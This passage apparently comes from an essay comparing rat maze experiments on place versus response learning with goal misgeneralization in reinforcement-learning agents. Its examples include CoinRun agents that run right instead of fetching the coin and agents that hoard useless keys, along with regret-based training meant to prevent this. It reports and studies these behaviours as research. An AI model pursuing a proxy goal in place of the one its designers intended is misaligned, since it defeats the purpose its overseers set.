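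One way to avoid this circularity is to estimate the weights in some tasks and use them to predict the result of another. Trabasso tried this with people. They saw patterns of the letters A, B, D, E and F, each either capital or small, and had to answer X or O. For one group the right answer depended on whether the A was a capital, and for another on whether the E was. For a third group both letters indicated the answer, so either was enough. Each group had 16 people and 128 trials. The group that could use either letter reached 90% correct in about 28 trials. The group that had to use the A took all 128 trials to reach 90%, and the group that had to use the E was still at about 73% when the experiment ended.

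Adding the learning rates of the two single-letter groups gave a prediction of 0.075 for the combined group, close to the observed rate of 0.070. But a different way of estimating the rate from the same group's errors gave 0.100. Trabasso recognised that the learning curves might not have the shape the theory requires. To check whether the estimation methods were at fault, he simulated 80 learners who followed the theory exactly. The two methods disagreed for these learners too, but in the opposite direction. No statistical test rejected the additive prediction, though the groups were so small and varied that the tests could have detected only a large failure.

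The theory did not predict that the A would be the stronger letter, and Trabasso found this out by training people. The weights also differed greatly between people. In another group, which had to use the E while one of the other letters stayed fixed, one person made no errors in 128 trials and another was wrong about half the time. A cue's weight therefore depends on the learner as well as the cue, and one group's average is a poor guide to an individual in the next.

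In a later, second thesis, Trabasso changed salience directly. He used colour, or a large difference between the stimuli, to draw attention towards a relevant cue or away from it. The explanation is no longer circular, because the experimenter decides which cue will be more noticeable before seeing any learning. It still covers only the cues that the experimenter thought of changing.

The model has other problems that better measurement would not fix. It assumes that all relevant cues gain control at the same rate, so if most of them favour the old place, further training can only strengthen the preference for it. But Packard's *Place Versus Response Learning Revisited in the Brain*, a short account of the plus-maze and its later use in neuroscience, reports that rats switch from going to the old place to making the old turn as training continues. The room stays the same throughout, so the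 number of cues alone cannot explain the switch.

The model also predicts that an animal learns about a weak cue faster when a strong one accompanies it, because adding any relevant cue raises θ for all of them. Experiments on landmarks often show the opposite. Leising and Blaisdell review evidence of *overshadowing*, in which animals learn less about a cue because a more noticeable cue predicts the same reward. If a bright lamp stands beside the food, a rat may learn little about the window behind it, even though it would have learned to use the window if there had been no lamp.

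### A yellow gem or a red line

Restle also applied his theory to Warren's 1953 experiments, in which monkeys learned to tell objects apart by colour, form or size. Colour was the dominant cue. Langosco and colleagues ran a similar test of competing cues on an RL agent in the second of their two mazes. They trained it to reach a yellow diagonal line, placed at random so that location could not serve as a proxy. They then put it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), not counting mazes where it had to pass through the line to get there.

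Whether this is goal misgeneralization depends on what the designers wanted. "Reach the yellow thing" and "reach the line" earned the same reward in training, and Langosco and colleagues call the result misgeneralization only assuming that the agent was meant to collect lines. The result does seem to show that colour is more salient to the network than shape. That would be unsurprising, since each pixel of an object carries its colour, while the network has to work out the shape from how several pixels are arranged.

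Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the cause and first examined the images the network receives. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, and the software shrinks it to 64 by 64. In a sample of 100 mazes, the shrinking erased the line about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. The agent could therefore see both objects in at most about half of the mazes, which makes the 89% figure much weaker evidence of a preference for colour.

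To study the preference itself, Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version with small mazes, no dead ends and objects in pure colours. This cut the computing time for a training run from 40 hours to 40 minutes. They trained over 1,000 agents, mostly in batches of 100. Agents in a batch differed only in their *random seed*, the number that determines an agent's starting weights and training mazes. Each agent then ran the same 1,000 test mazes for each pair of objects. Trained agents took about 4 steps to reach an object and a randomly moving agent took 96, so a loss of skill was easy to tell from a change of preference. Because an agent heading for one object stepped on the other by accident about 20% of the time, Ramanauskas and Şimşek counted 80% of first choices as a full preference.

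As before, most agents that had learned to find a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line. But many preferred a green line to the yellow gem. A general preference for colour over shape cannot explain this difference, because neither line is yellow.

The proposed explanation depends on how a computer stores colour. Each pixel reaches the network as three numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is high in red and green and has no blue, so the network can find a yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both. Suppose it relies on the green channel and the background is black. A red line is then invisible to it, so it goes to the yellow gem, the only object it can detect. A green line looks exactly like the yellow line used in training in that channel, and the agent prefers it to the gem. The same agent therefore appears to follow colour when the line is red and shape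 when the line is green.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek concluded that the agents' behaviour came from an arbitrary choice of channel. Several results support this. The red and green lines had given different results on textured backgrounds, whose colours were unevenly spread over the channels, but most of that difference disappeared on a black background. When the agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, they split about evenly. Many had no strong preference, as one would expect if they used both channels. Agents that preferred the green line to the red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, and the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second.

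The choice of channel explains much of the preference for the yellow line, but not everything the agents learned. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it had apparently learned something about shape as well. A more serious problem for this explanation came from 100 agents that learned to find a red line on a black background. Red is visible in only one channel, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected these agents to choose a yellow line over a red gem. About half went to the gem, and the researchers could not say why.

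The study also shows that human categories are a poor guide to the cues an agent uses. Langosco and colleagues described the test as a choice between colour and shape, as anyone looking at the screen would. But "yellow" is not a single cue for a network that receives red and green separately, and a line that has vanished from the image cannot be a cue. The experimenters whose rats were smelling the paint had made a similar mistake.

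### Predictivity and availability

A feature can influence a network because it predicts the right answer reliably or because the network can extract it easily. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call the first property *predictivity* and the second *availability*. They created artificial classification tasks with two features and varied the two properties separately, for instance by making one feature larger in the input. They then measured how much a network relied on the more available feature at the expense of the more predictive one. Linear models showed little of this bias, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

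Restle's theory makes a similar distinction, with a cue's relevance corresponding to predictivity and its weight roughly to availability. In his model, however, an irrelevant cue only slows learning and eventually drops out, no matter how noticeable it is. The form of the model given above also can't represent a cue that predicts the food nine times out of ten. This omission matters because a proxy goal may earn slightly less reward than the intended goal and still be much easier to learn. The networks that Hermann and colleagues studied could go on relying on a less predictive but easier-to-learn feature after training, but they were classifiers that received the correct answer for every example. An RL agent may not make the same trade-off, because its own actions affect which situations it learns from.

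Colour and shape were equally predictive in the yellow-line maze, since both identified the goal every time. So are place and turn in a dual-solution task. Such tasks are useful for measuring availability because both solutions are rewarded equally. But the measurement may not carry over to other tasks. In Brown and Young's 2026 mazes, shape usually outweighed colour, so networks have no fixed ranking of the two that one could look up before training.

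### Predicting salience before training

Experimenters can usually predict the direction of an effect in rats. Adding distinct objects around a maze should help place learning and hinder response learning, and removing them should do the reverse. It is much harder to predict which of two particular cues a rat will follow in a new room. An experimenter could train separate groups on each cue, estimate the weights and combine them as Trabasso did, but overshadowing may make the prediction inaccurate, and the result would be an average over animals that may differ widely.

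Researchers who work with networks can inspect the exact input, so they can rule out some cues before training. For example, they can establish that a line disappears when the image shrinks, or that a red object leaves no trace in the green channel. Shepard, by contrast, spent years trying to rule out cues from the floor of his maze. Network researchers can also make a remaining cue larger or brighter and expect it to gain influence, and they can train many copies to see how often each preference develops.

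This lets them estimate how likely the next agent is to have a given preference, but not predict which one it will have. Langosco and colleagues had found the same behaviour with several random seeds, whereas in the simplified maze the seed alone could change which object an agent pursued. Some outcomes are also so rare that a small sample will probably miss them. Of the 512 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly capable. If such an agent turns up once in 512 runs, a batch of 100 has only about an 18% chance of including one, and it would take more than 1,500 runs to raise the chance to 95%. Ramanauskas and Şimşek point out that nobody could afford to train a frontier AI model that many times, and that what researchers learn about one trained model may no longer hold if its developers train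 it again with a different seed.

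## Varying the starting point and the place of the reward

Designers who cannot predict which cue an agent will follow can instead change its training so that following the wrong one earns less reward. They can do this by varying the training levels, though most kinds of variation have no such effect. CoinRun comes from Procgen, a set of games that generate a new layout for every level, so that agents have to learn general skills instead of memorizing routes. This variety made the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained good at jumping and dodging, but the training lacked the "diversity of a different sort", as they call it, that would have separated "get the coin" from "go right".

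In the plus-maze, we can work out exactly which variation would help. Suppose a rat starts from the north arm and finds food at the end of the west arm, on its right. The table shows how often each of three strategies would lead the rat to the food if the experimenter changed one thing from trial to trial.

| What changes between trials | Going to the same place | Turning right | Heading west |
|---|---|---|---|
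| The colour of the walls | Always | Always | Always |
| The start alternates between north and south, and the food stays in the west arm | Always | Half the time | Always |
| The start alternates between north and south, and the food is always on the rat's right | Half the time | Always | Half the time |
| The maze shifts sideways, so that the west and east arms take turns ending at the food | Always | Half the time | Half the time |

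Repainting the walls, however often, doesn't change which of these strategies earns the reward. When rats start from opposite arms, always making the same turn fails half the time, but going to the same place and heading in the same direction both still work, so Blodgett could object that Tolman's rats might have learned a direction. Shifting the maze separates place from both turn and direction, but most of Skinner's rats failed to learn the place this way, apparently because they didn't notice the shift. So the variation has to change which strategy earns the reward, and the learner has to be able to tell the situations apart.

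### One starting point or several

Two animals that always start from the same place can perform equally well and still have learned very different things. Eichenbaum, Stewart and Morris (1990), in *Hippocampal representation in place learning*, showed this using a water maze with a hidden platform. They compared intact rats with rats in which they had cut the fornix, a bundle of fibres that connects the hippocampus with deeper parts of the brain.

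Fortin (2018), in *Declarative, Episodic, and Semantic Memory*, reproduces a figure comparing two versions of the task. In the usual version, the rat starts from any of four points around the pool, in mixed order, and the experimenter times how long it takes to reach the platform. Intact rats soon become faster, but rats with hippocampal damage do not. In the other version, which Eichenbaum and colleagues used, the rat always starts from the same point. Intact rats and rats with a cut fornix both learned this version quickly, although those with a cut fornix took slightly longer to reach their best times. After training, the rats with a cut fornix occasionally just missed the platform, but more often their swimming was indistinguishable from that of intact rats.

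Both groups had been using several distant objects in the room to find the platform, so the rats with a cut fornix had learned more than a fixed series of movements. But when Eichenbaum and colleagues changed the objects or the starting point in probe trials, these rats could not use what they had learned. The intact rats swam straight to the platform from starting points they had never used. The rats with a cut fornix did badly from the new points, though they still did well on trials from the old one.

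The contrast between one starting point and four probably combines separate experiments. Eichenbaum (2017), in *The role of the hippocampus in navigation is memory*, attributes the finding that rats failed with several starting points to a 1982 study by Morris and colleagues, who had damaged the hippocampus, not the fornix. This difference in damage is unlikely to explain the contrast, because Hannesson (1995), in *Recovery of Spatial Performance in the Morris Water Maze*, found that cutting the fornix also severely impaired rats in the water maze, and cites a 1989 study with the same result.

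The intact rats could find the platform from new starting points, even though their training never required it. A constant start therefore allows a narrow solution but does not force one, and which solution an animal learns depends on the abilities it brings to the task. Eichenbaum also suggests that the start was less constant than it looks. A rat in an open pool takes a different path on each search, so it effectively learns to reach the platform by many routes. The walls of a plus-maze prevent this. An RL agent that tries random actions early in training may likewise encounter variety that its designers did not plan.

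The damaged rats had trouble finding the platform, which looks more like a loss of skill than goal misgeneralization. They did not swim efficiently to some other spot, as the CoinRun agent runs efficiently to the end of the level. One theory is that a rat needs its hippocampus to get to a place but not to know where the place is. Poulter, Austen and colleagues explored this by comparing rats that swam to the hidden platform with rats that experimenters transported there. Their results suggest that intact rats need to sense their own movement on the way to learn the place. A damaged rat at a new starting point might therefore know where the platform is but be unable to work out a route. Varied starts can teach an animal to work out routes as well as rule out wrong solutions, and a poor score from a new start doesn't show whether the animal lacked that skill or had learned a wrong solution.

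Moving the reward can also expose a narrow solution. Hannesson trained rats with a cut fornix extensively with the platform in one position. They eventually swam directly to it, and searched in the right area when he removed it, so they seemed to have recovered. When he moved the platform, much of the impairment came back and lasted until they had again had extensive training. Hannesson concluded that the rats had mastered the first position with a limited ability that the operation had spared, and had not regained their general ability to learn places. More tests with the platform in the first position would not have revealed this.

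### Random coins on 2% of levels

Langosco and colleagues varied the place of the reward in CoinRun by training several agents, each with the coin randomly placed in a different number of training levels and at the right-hand end in the rest. On ordinary levels, they counted how often an agent died or got stuck, which is a failure of skill. On levels with randomly placed coins, they counted how often it missed the coin and reached the end, which is goal misgeneralization.

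Placing the coin at random on just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and higher percentages reduced it further. At 2%, the agent had only a small incentive to seek the coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else in the game earns any. An agent that ignores the coin and always runs right still collects it on the 98% of levels where it is at the end, and sometimes bumps into it on the others, so it loses at most 0.2 points per level on average.

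Langosco and colleagues also varied the position of the cheese in their maze game in another way, which helped much less. They placed the cheese at random within a region at the top right corner, and trained agents with regions of different sizes, from 1 to 16. Agents trained with a larger region did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because the corner no longer predicted the cheese's position perfectly.

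The result is less surprising if the agents had learned a slightly different proxy. Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on any square of a five-by-five region. An agent that went to the corner square and stopped would find the cheese in only one maze out of 25, and training would soon correct it. But an agent that goes to the region and then looks for cheese nearby will find it every time. Whether a level is distinguishing depends on the proxy, and for this one the share of distinguishing levels remains zero even when the cheese moves around inside the region.

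The random coins in CoinRun could be anywhere the agent could reach, so even when only 2% of levels had them, many of those levels would count against a rule of this kind. The two games differ in too many other ways for a direct comparison, but the results suggest that a few examples with the reward in widely spread places can do more to discourage such a rule than many examples with it close to its usual place.

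### Average loss and worst-case loss

These experimenters all knew which rival solution they wanted to rule out. Curtis, for example, varied the starting unit to rule out counting, but his rats could still use the floor. The designers of a complex RL agent may not be able to list the possible proxies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore studied a training method that searches for levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, without requiring the designers to specify the proxy.

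They first measure how much reward an agent can lose by pursuing a proxy goal. The *return* on a level is the total reward the agent collects there, with later reward counting for less. A level is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return for the intended goal. Suppose such levels make up a share α of the training distribution and a larger share β of the situations the agent meets after training, and all other levels are non-distinguishing. The dangerous case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1, because pursuing the proxy then rarely lowers the return in training but can lower it in almost every situation afterwards.

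In a hypothetical example, a mouse is trained to find cheese in a maze. Its return is 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 otherwise, ignoring the discount for time. In 99% of the training mazes, the cheese is in the top left corner. A mouse that always runs to that corner gets an average return of 0.99 in training, which is 0.01 below the maximum. If the cheese is never in that corner after training, the same mouse gets 0.

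The first theorem formalizes the point that training that stops within ε of the best average return can settle on a proxy if α is no larger than ε. It also shows that such a policy can fall more than βC short of the best average return after training. For the mouse, α is 0.01, β is 1, and C can be any number below 1, such as 0.95. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average return could therefore produce a mouse that later falls more than 0.95 short.

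Training that got closer than 0.01 to the optimum would rule this mouse out. But if only one maze in 100,000 had its cheese outside the corner, training would have to get within 0.00001, which is very hard for a neural network. Training for longer may not be enough. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents substantially longer in one of their games, the agents became only slightly more robust.

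Their alternative is to judge a policy by its *expected regret*, the amount by which it falls short of the best that any policy could do on the same level:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here θ is the level, V(π; θ) is the average return of policy π on it, and the maximum is over all policies π′. The *minimax expected regret* objective, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951, selects the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. One can picture an adversary that picks, for each policy, the levels where that policy has the most regret.

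Average return and minimax regret can rank policies in opposite order. A clumsy mouse that heads for the cheese in every maze but gets lost 2% of the time loses 0.02 on average in training, twice as much as the mouse that always runs to the corner. The mouse with the wrong goal therefore has the higher average return. But its regret is 1 whenever the cheese is outside the corner, while the clumsy mouse's regret never exceeds 0.02, so the clumsy mouse does much better on minimax regret.

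According to the second theorem, a policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best possible average return after training, whatever α and β are. The policy can see which level it is on, so some policy does as well as possible on every level, and the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε on every level, and so also on average over any mix of levels it meets later.

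The theorem does not depend on what the proxy is, and its guarantee covers incompetence as well as wrong goals. The converse also holds, since only a minimax regret policy can be robust to every possible change in the mix of levels. The guarantee applies only to levels the adversary could choose. If the adversary does not quite find the worst levels, the guarantee weakens in proportion.

The guarantee also weakens if the policy cannot tell levels apart, as Skinner's rats show. If the two positions of a maze look the same, and the food is to the right in one and to the left in the other, no rule can give the rat a better than even chance of choosing the correct side in both. The smallest possible worst-case regret is then one half instead of zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for such cases that allows for the regret no single policy can avoid.

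Choosing training levels by regret avoids mazes that have no solution, such as those where walls surround the cheese. No policy could do better than zero in such a maze, so the regret is zero and the adversary gains nothing by selecting it. Training on the levels where the agent scores lowest might seem simpler, but it could select these mazes, where every policy scores the same and the agent has nothing to learn.

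### Selecting levels by regret in practice

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three maze games on a 15-by-15 grid, with a mouse as the player. The table shows how the levels differed. The classification of levels is approximate, because in some mazes the same route happens to serve both the intended goal and the proxy.

| Game | Levels where the proxy costs nothing | Levels where the proxy costs reward | Share of costly levels needed with ordinary training |
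|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese elsewhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests | About 10% |

Ordinary training here means *domain randomization*, in which the software draws every batch of levels from the same fixed distribution. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten. They also trained some agents without any distinguishing levels and others only on distinguishing levels. They tested all the agents only on distinguishing levels.

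Agents trained with too few distinguishing levels did badly on this test. They still did well on the other levels, and they scored highly on the test levels when measured by the proxy, so they had kept their skills but were using them for the wrong goal.

It is hard to draw a general rule from these thresholds. In CoinRun, 2% of levels had been enough for a large improvement, but in two of these games agents still pursued the proxy at 1% and needed around 10%. Designers therefore can't assume that a small amount of variation will work in a new task because it worked in another. The maze experiments on rats, or at least Tolman's place task, don't help with this question. Half of all trials in that task distinguished place from turn, so it could show that rats learn a place under those conditions, but not how few such trials would have been enough.

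The regret-based methods come from a field called *unsupervised environment design*. In each of them, an adversary, which is part of the training software, keeps a store of levels on which the current agent seems to have high regret. The agent trains on levels from the store, and the adversary updates its estimates as the agent improves. The two methods differ in where the levels come from:

- *Robust prioritized level replay* draws new levels from the original training distribution and keeps those with the highest regret.
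- *ACCEL* does the same, but also makes small random edits to stored levels and keeps the edited versions if they have high regret.

A distinguishing level that comes up once can return many times. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could produce variants of a distinguishing level but could not make a non-distinguishing level distinguishing.

The adversary also needs a value for the agent's regret, which depends on the best possible return on a level. That return is unknown in realistic settings, so the researchers tried two ways of obtaining it. They either estimated it as the highest return the agent had achieved on that level or calculated it exactly by using a separate algorithm to solve each maze.

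In Cheese in the Corner, ordinary training failed when 1% of the training levels were distinguishing levels, but every combination of method and regret measure worked, and some worked with a smaller share. ACCEL with exact regret did best. It was robust in all three games at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000. Level replay with estimated regret was the least robust of the regret-based combinations.

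The researchers also recorded the adversary's choices and found that, in almost every condition, it selected distinguishing levels far more often than they occurred in the original distribution. This supports the theory's explanation, because the agents improved where the adversary had found levels that exposed the proxy. Performance fell as these levels became rarer because an adversary can only repeat a level it has already encountered. When the original distribution contained no distinguishing levels, the main versions of both methods had none to select. In a further experiment, ACCEL's edits created distinguishing levels, and it could then prevent goal misgeneralization even when the original distribution contained none.

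To see where the agents succeeded, Abdel Sadek and colleagues took a single maze layout, put the cheese in 122 different positions and tested one trained agent from each condition. As the share of distinguishing levels rose or the method became more advanced, the agents reached the cheese in more of the positions, with no abrupt switch from the corner to the cheese. An agent can thus pursue the intended goal in part of a maze and the proxy in the rest. A test with only a few positions could easily overstate or understate how often an agent pursues the intended goal.

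### Why the method failed in Keys and Chests

In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns reward only for opening chests, and opening each chest uses up a key. When chests are plentiful and keys are scarce, every key is useful, so an agent can do well by treating keys as valuable in themselves. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then reversed the ratio. The agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and collecting them delayed its reward.

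In the version that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary randomization. They attribute this to the estimate, which uses the highest return so far to approximate the best possible return. This approximation is good only if the agent sometimes does very well by luck. That is unlikely in a maze with just three chests, because an agent wandering around for keys will rarely open them all.

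A made-up example shows how this misleads the adversary. Suppose that in a maze with ten keys and three chests, the agent always opens one chest and has never opened more. Its estimated regret is zero, although it could have opened two more. In a maze with three keys and ten chests, it opens two on average but has once opened three, so its estimated regret is one. The adversary will choose the second maze, where the agent has less to learn and collecting keys is the right thing to do.

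ACCEL's ability to edit levels seems to have worsened the problem, because it gave the adversary more ways to follow its wrong regret estimates. Level replay, which can only keep or discard the levels it draws, was less affected. ACCEL worked in this game too when it used exact regret, so the failure came from the estimate rather than the objective.

The best results imply less about other tasks because they relied on exact regret, which the researchers could calculate because an algorithm can solve a small maze. Designers who already have a program that finds the best solution to every level have less need to train an agent. In harder tasks they will have to estimate regret, and their estimates are likely to be worst on levels where the agent has never succeeded. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest training a second network to find out how well an agent could do on each level, or using the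 predictions of a network that estimates future reward.

Experimenters who work with rats do not have this difficulty, because they put the food in the maze themselves and so know on every trial whether the rat could have done better. They could apply the same principle by giving a rat extra trials from whichever arm it starts from when it makes errors. That would be a counterpart to regret-based training, but the place and response experiments were not designed to test it, so the correspondence here is only an analogy.

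### What the training must include

Selecting levels by regret works only if training can include distinguishing levels. This is easy in a simulator, where the software can put cheese anywhere, but harder if the situations that matter arise only in the real world. If every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, no method of choosing among them will help. Trinh and colleagues studied a different approach in 2024, in which the agent detects that a situation is unfamiliar and asks an expert what to do, with a penalty for asking.

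The reward also has to be correct on the distinguishing levels. This is easy in CoinRun, where the coin is worth 10 points wherever it is. But designers who have overlooked a kind of situation have probably not checked how their reward function scores it. If the function is wrong there, an agent that behaves sensibly will appear to have high regret, and the adversary will keep selecting those levels until the agent is trained out of the sensible behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such rare cases, and propose that future methods treat the intended goal as uncertain there and encourage the agent to act safely. Even a reward that is correct on every level cannot penalise an agent for pursuing the reward itself, since the agent never loses any reward by doing so.

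Abdel Sadek and colleagues are nevertheless optimistic that the method will improve as AI systems do. A more capable system should also make a more capable adversary, better at finding or constructing the rare levels where an agent goes wrong. Finding those levels matters because variation that only strengthens an agent's skills could make goal misgeneralization more harmful, since the agent would be better at pursuing the wrong goal. But a stronger adversary helps only if its regret estimates are sound. In Keys and Chests, the more flexible of the two adversaries did more harm when the estimates were poor.

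## How much training is given and how it is spaced

A rat's choice on a probe trial can change with more training alone. Ritchie, Aeschliman and Pierce (1950) and Hicks (1964) found this in dual-solution tasks. Goodman reports that most animals go to the old place after limited training and make the old turn after extensive training. Packard and McGaugh saw the same change between probes on day 8 and day 16, when the rats had completed about twice as many training trials.

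*Overtraining* means continuing trials after performance has stopped improving. Its effect in the plus-maze did not settle the dispute between Hull and Tolman, because both could have predicted it. In Hull's theory, a habit is still weak early in training, so something else can guide the rat. Tolman had named too many repetitions as a cause of narrow maps.

The timing of the change seems to depend on the maze. *Rodent maze studies*, a review, reports that it happens within a few weeks in simple T-, Y- and W-shaped mazes. It takes longer in larger environments but still happens, especially if there are so few starting points and goals that the animal keeps repeating the same paths and turns. Overtraining therefore works together with the lack of variation, because a thousand trials repeat the same turn a thousand times only if they all start from the same arm.

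### Rats that do not shift

Some experiments have found no overall shift. In *Knockdown of zif268 in the Posterior Dorsolateral Striatum Does Not Enduringly Disrupt a Response Memory of a Rewarded T-Maze Task*, 12 rats learned to fetch sucrose from one arm of a T-maze and had probes on days 8 and 16. Their running times had levelled off by day 5. At both probes, about half of the rats went to the old place and half made the old turn. Eight of the 12 changed strategy between the probes, so roughly equal numbers must have switched in each direction. If rats picked an arm at random both times, eight or more would change in about one such experiment in five. These rats may have had no settled preference, but two probes each are too few to tell.

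McGonagle, O'Shea and Commins (2008) also found that overtrained animals did not switch to an *egocentric* strategy, one based on the animal's own movements. They suggest that an animal probably holds just one solution to a problem instead of learning several automatically. If so, overtraining cannot simply bring out a turn the animal has been learning all along.

In water mazes the order is sometimes reversed. Goodman cites Asem and Holland (2013) and several later studies in which rats at first made the same turn and then, with further training, began to swim to the old place. McDonald and White (1994) found no preference either way. Goodman's partial explanation is that swimming is stressful. Restraint and the smell of a predator both make rats rely more on response strategies, so stress from the water could favour the turn at first. Rats might then switch to the place as they get used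 to the water, but this part of the explanation needs its own test.

The rat's sex may also matter. Some evidence suggests that only males shift from place to response, while females mostly go to the place when their estrogen is high and mostly make the turn when it is low. Other studies found no preference in females, even after accounting for the estrous cycle.

Another exception occurs when the rat has to do a memory task after the turn. In *A Secondary Working Memory Challenge Preserves Primary Place Strategies Despite Overtraining* (Gardner, Uttaro and colleagues, 2013), rats made two choices in a row in a maze. When the second choice required them to remember recent spatial information, overtraining no longer led to a response strategy at the first choice. Control experiments traced this effect to the memory demand rather than to other features of the second choice. However, adding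 the memory task after rats had already formed a response habit at the first choice did not reverse the habit.

This suggests acting early to prevent a fixed habit. It also shows that the number of trials is not enough to predict a rat's strategy, since two rats can make the same first choice equally often but use different strategies because of what follows that choice.

### Massed and spaced trials

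The time between trials also affects what rats learn. Thompson and Thompson (1949) and Wingard and colleagues (2015) compared *massed* training, with about 30 seconds between trials, and *spaced* training, with 15 to 30 minutes between them. Rats learned place tasks faster when the trials were massed and response tasks faster when they were spaced. The spacing an experimenter chooses could therefore determine which kind of learning appears easier.

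Only one strategy works in each of these tasks, so the results show how quickly rats solve each task but not which strategy they would choose when both work. One possible explanation is that rats tend to go back to where they last ate, which may also have slowed Tolman's response group. If a rat remembers that place better after 30 seconds than after half an hour, short gaps between trials would help it in a place task and hinder it in a response task.

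Spacing has no obvious counterpart in the training of RL agents. A rat's memory fades or consolidates between trials, but an agent's weights don't change between updates, however far apart those are. Agents like those trained in CoinRun also carry nothing from one level to the next except through their weights. The order in which an animal meets different kinds of experience does have a counterpart in artificial agents, but order is a different variable from spacing.

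### Devaluing the reward

A place probe shows where a rat goes but not whether it goes there for the food. A rat that runs to the west arm may expect pellets, or it may have formed a habit of running towards the poster above that arm. Outcome devaluation can distinguish between these explanations. Kosaki and colleagues explain the procedure, which researchers developed in experiments where rats pressed a lever for food.

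The experimenter devalues the food away from the place of training, for example by pairing it with illness, and then tests the animal at the lever or in the maze with no food present. An animal that acts because it expects the food should now act less, or more slowly, while one that acts from habit should continue as before.

The test has to be run without food. If the rat pressed the lever and got a pellet that now disgusted it, the bad experience could weaken the habit directly, and even a purely habitual rat would soon stop pressing. Without pellets, any immediate effect of devaluation has to come from what the rat knows about the outcome of its action.

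*Cognitive and neural determinants of response strategy in the dual-solution plus-maze task*, a study of mice by De Leonibus, Mele and colleagues, found that after overtraining, devaluing the food did not change the mice's choice from their usual starting arm. When they started from the opposite arm, however, it made them less likely to use the response strategy, as if the turn still depended on the food's value. Kosaki and colleagues point out that the devaluation took six days, during which normal maze training continued. The mice therefore repeatedly met the food in the maze after it had become unpleasant, which may have punished the turn itself.

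In their own first experiment, devaluing the food shifted the rats' choices from the old place to the old turn, although the rats had needed only about 38 trials on average to reach the learning criterion. The turn had therefore become a habit, independent of the food's current value, without overtraining.

Kosaki and colleagues could have checked this with a task that rats can solve only by learning which way to turn, but rats take longer to learn such a task, and the additional training might itself have made them insensitive to devaluation. They instead used rats with hippocampal damage, which rely on the turn without extra trials. To encourage the intact rats to rely on place, they lit the maze unevenly with two lamps and surrounded it with posters, a curtain and a television monitor.

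The ten intact rats in this experiment mostly went to the old place, whether or not the pellets had been devalued. Devaluation did make them slower to get there, an effect that someone recording only their choices would have missed. The 12 rats with hippocampal damage were no slower after devaluation, although this difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance. Kosaki and colleagues suggest that the intact rats had hardly learned the turn, because the room made it so easy to navigate by place, and so had no habit to fall back on when they no longer wanted the pellets.

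### Overtraining and reward schedules

Adams (1982) gave the classic demonstration that overtraining can make an action independent of its outcome. He trained rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, some for 100 rewarded presses and others for 500. He then made sucrose aversive to some rats in each group by pairing it with a drug that causes nausea, and tested all the rats with the lever but without sucrose. Among rats trained for 100 rewarded presses, those with the aversion pressed less than the others, but among those trained for 500, the aversion made little difference.

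Sage and Knowlton found something similar in a maze with eight arms. As Kosaki and colleagues describe it, lights marked the four randomly chosen arms that contained food, and the rats learned to run to them. Devaluing the food slowed the rats down early in training, but not after extended training. The rats ran to the lights accurately at both stages, so a probe that recorded only where they went would have given the same result each time.

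Overtraining can therefore have two effects. In the plus-maze, it replaces one behaviour with another, and a probe from the opposite arm reveals the change. With the lever and the lit arms, the behaviour stays the same but stops depending on its outcome, which only devaluation reveals. A designer who checks whether an agent still goes to the right object after long training is testing only for the first effect.

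The amount of training is also not the only thing that makes lever-pressing habitual. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams (1983) compared two ways of scheduling rewards:

- On a *ratio schedule*, the rat has to press a certain number of times, on average, for each reward. If it takes 20 presses, a rat that presses 20 times a minute earns one pellet a minute, and one that presses 40 times earns two.
- On an *interval schedule*, a pellet becomes available after a certain time, on average, and the next press delivers it. If the interval averages a minute, both rats earn about one pellet a minute.

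After devaluation, rats trained on the ratio schedule reduced their pressing much more than rats trained on the interval schedule. Anthony Dickinson later proposed that an animal keeps acting for the sake of an outcome as long as it experiences a link between how much it acts and how much reward it gets. On an interval schedule, this link is weak from the start because pressing faster brings hardly any more food. On a ratio schedule, the link is strong at first, but a well-trained rat presses so steadily that it rarely experiences what happens when it presses less. If he is right, overtraining and interval schedules produce habits in the same way.

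A rat that has mastered the plus-maze turns right and eats on every trial, so it no longer gathers evidence about what happens when it doesn't turn right. The CoinRun agent also stops gathering this evidence once it runs right on every level. The comparison is an analogy, not an experimental result, because the agent's training never gave it a separate representation of what the coin was worth.

It is also uncertain how far the overtraining effect extends beyond rats. *Shifting the balance between goals and habits* (de Wit et al., 2018) reports five attempts to produce habits in people by overtraining them. Two experiments used versions of a task in which people learned to avoid something unpleasant, one used a task in which they learned to earn rewards, and two tried to repeat the only published demonstration of the effect in people, in which volunteers pressed buttons for snacks. Longer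 training did not make people less sensitive to devaluation in any of the five.

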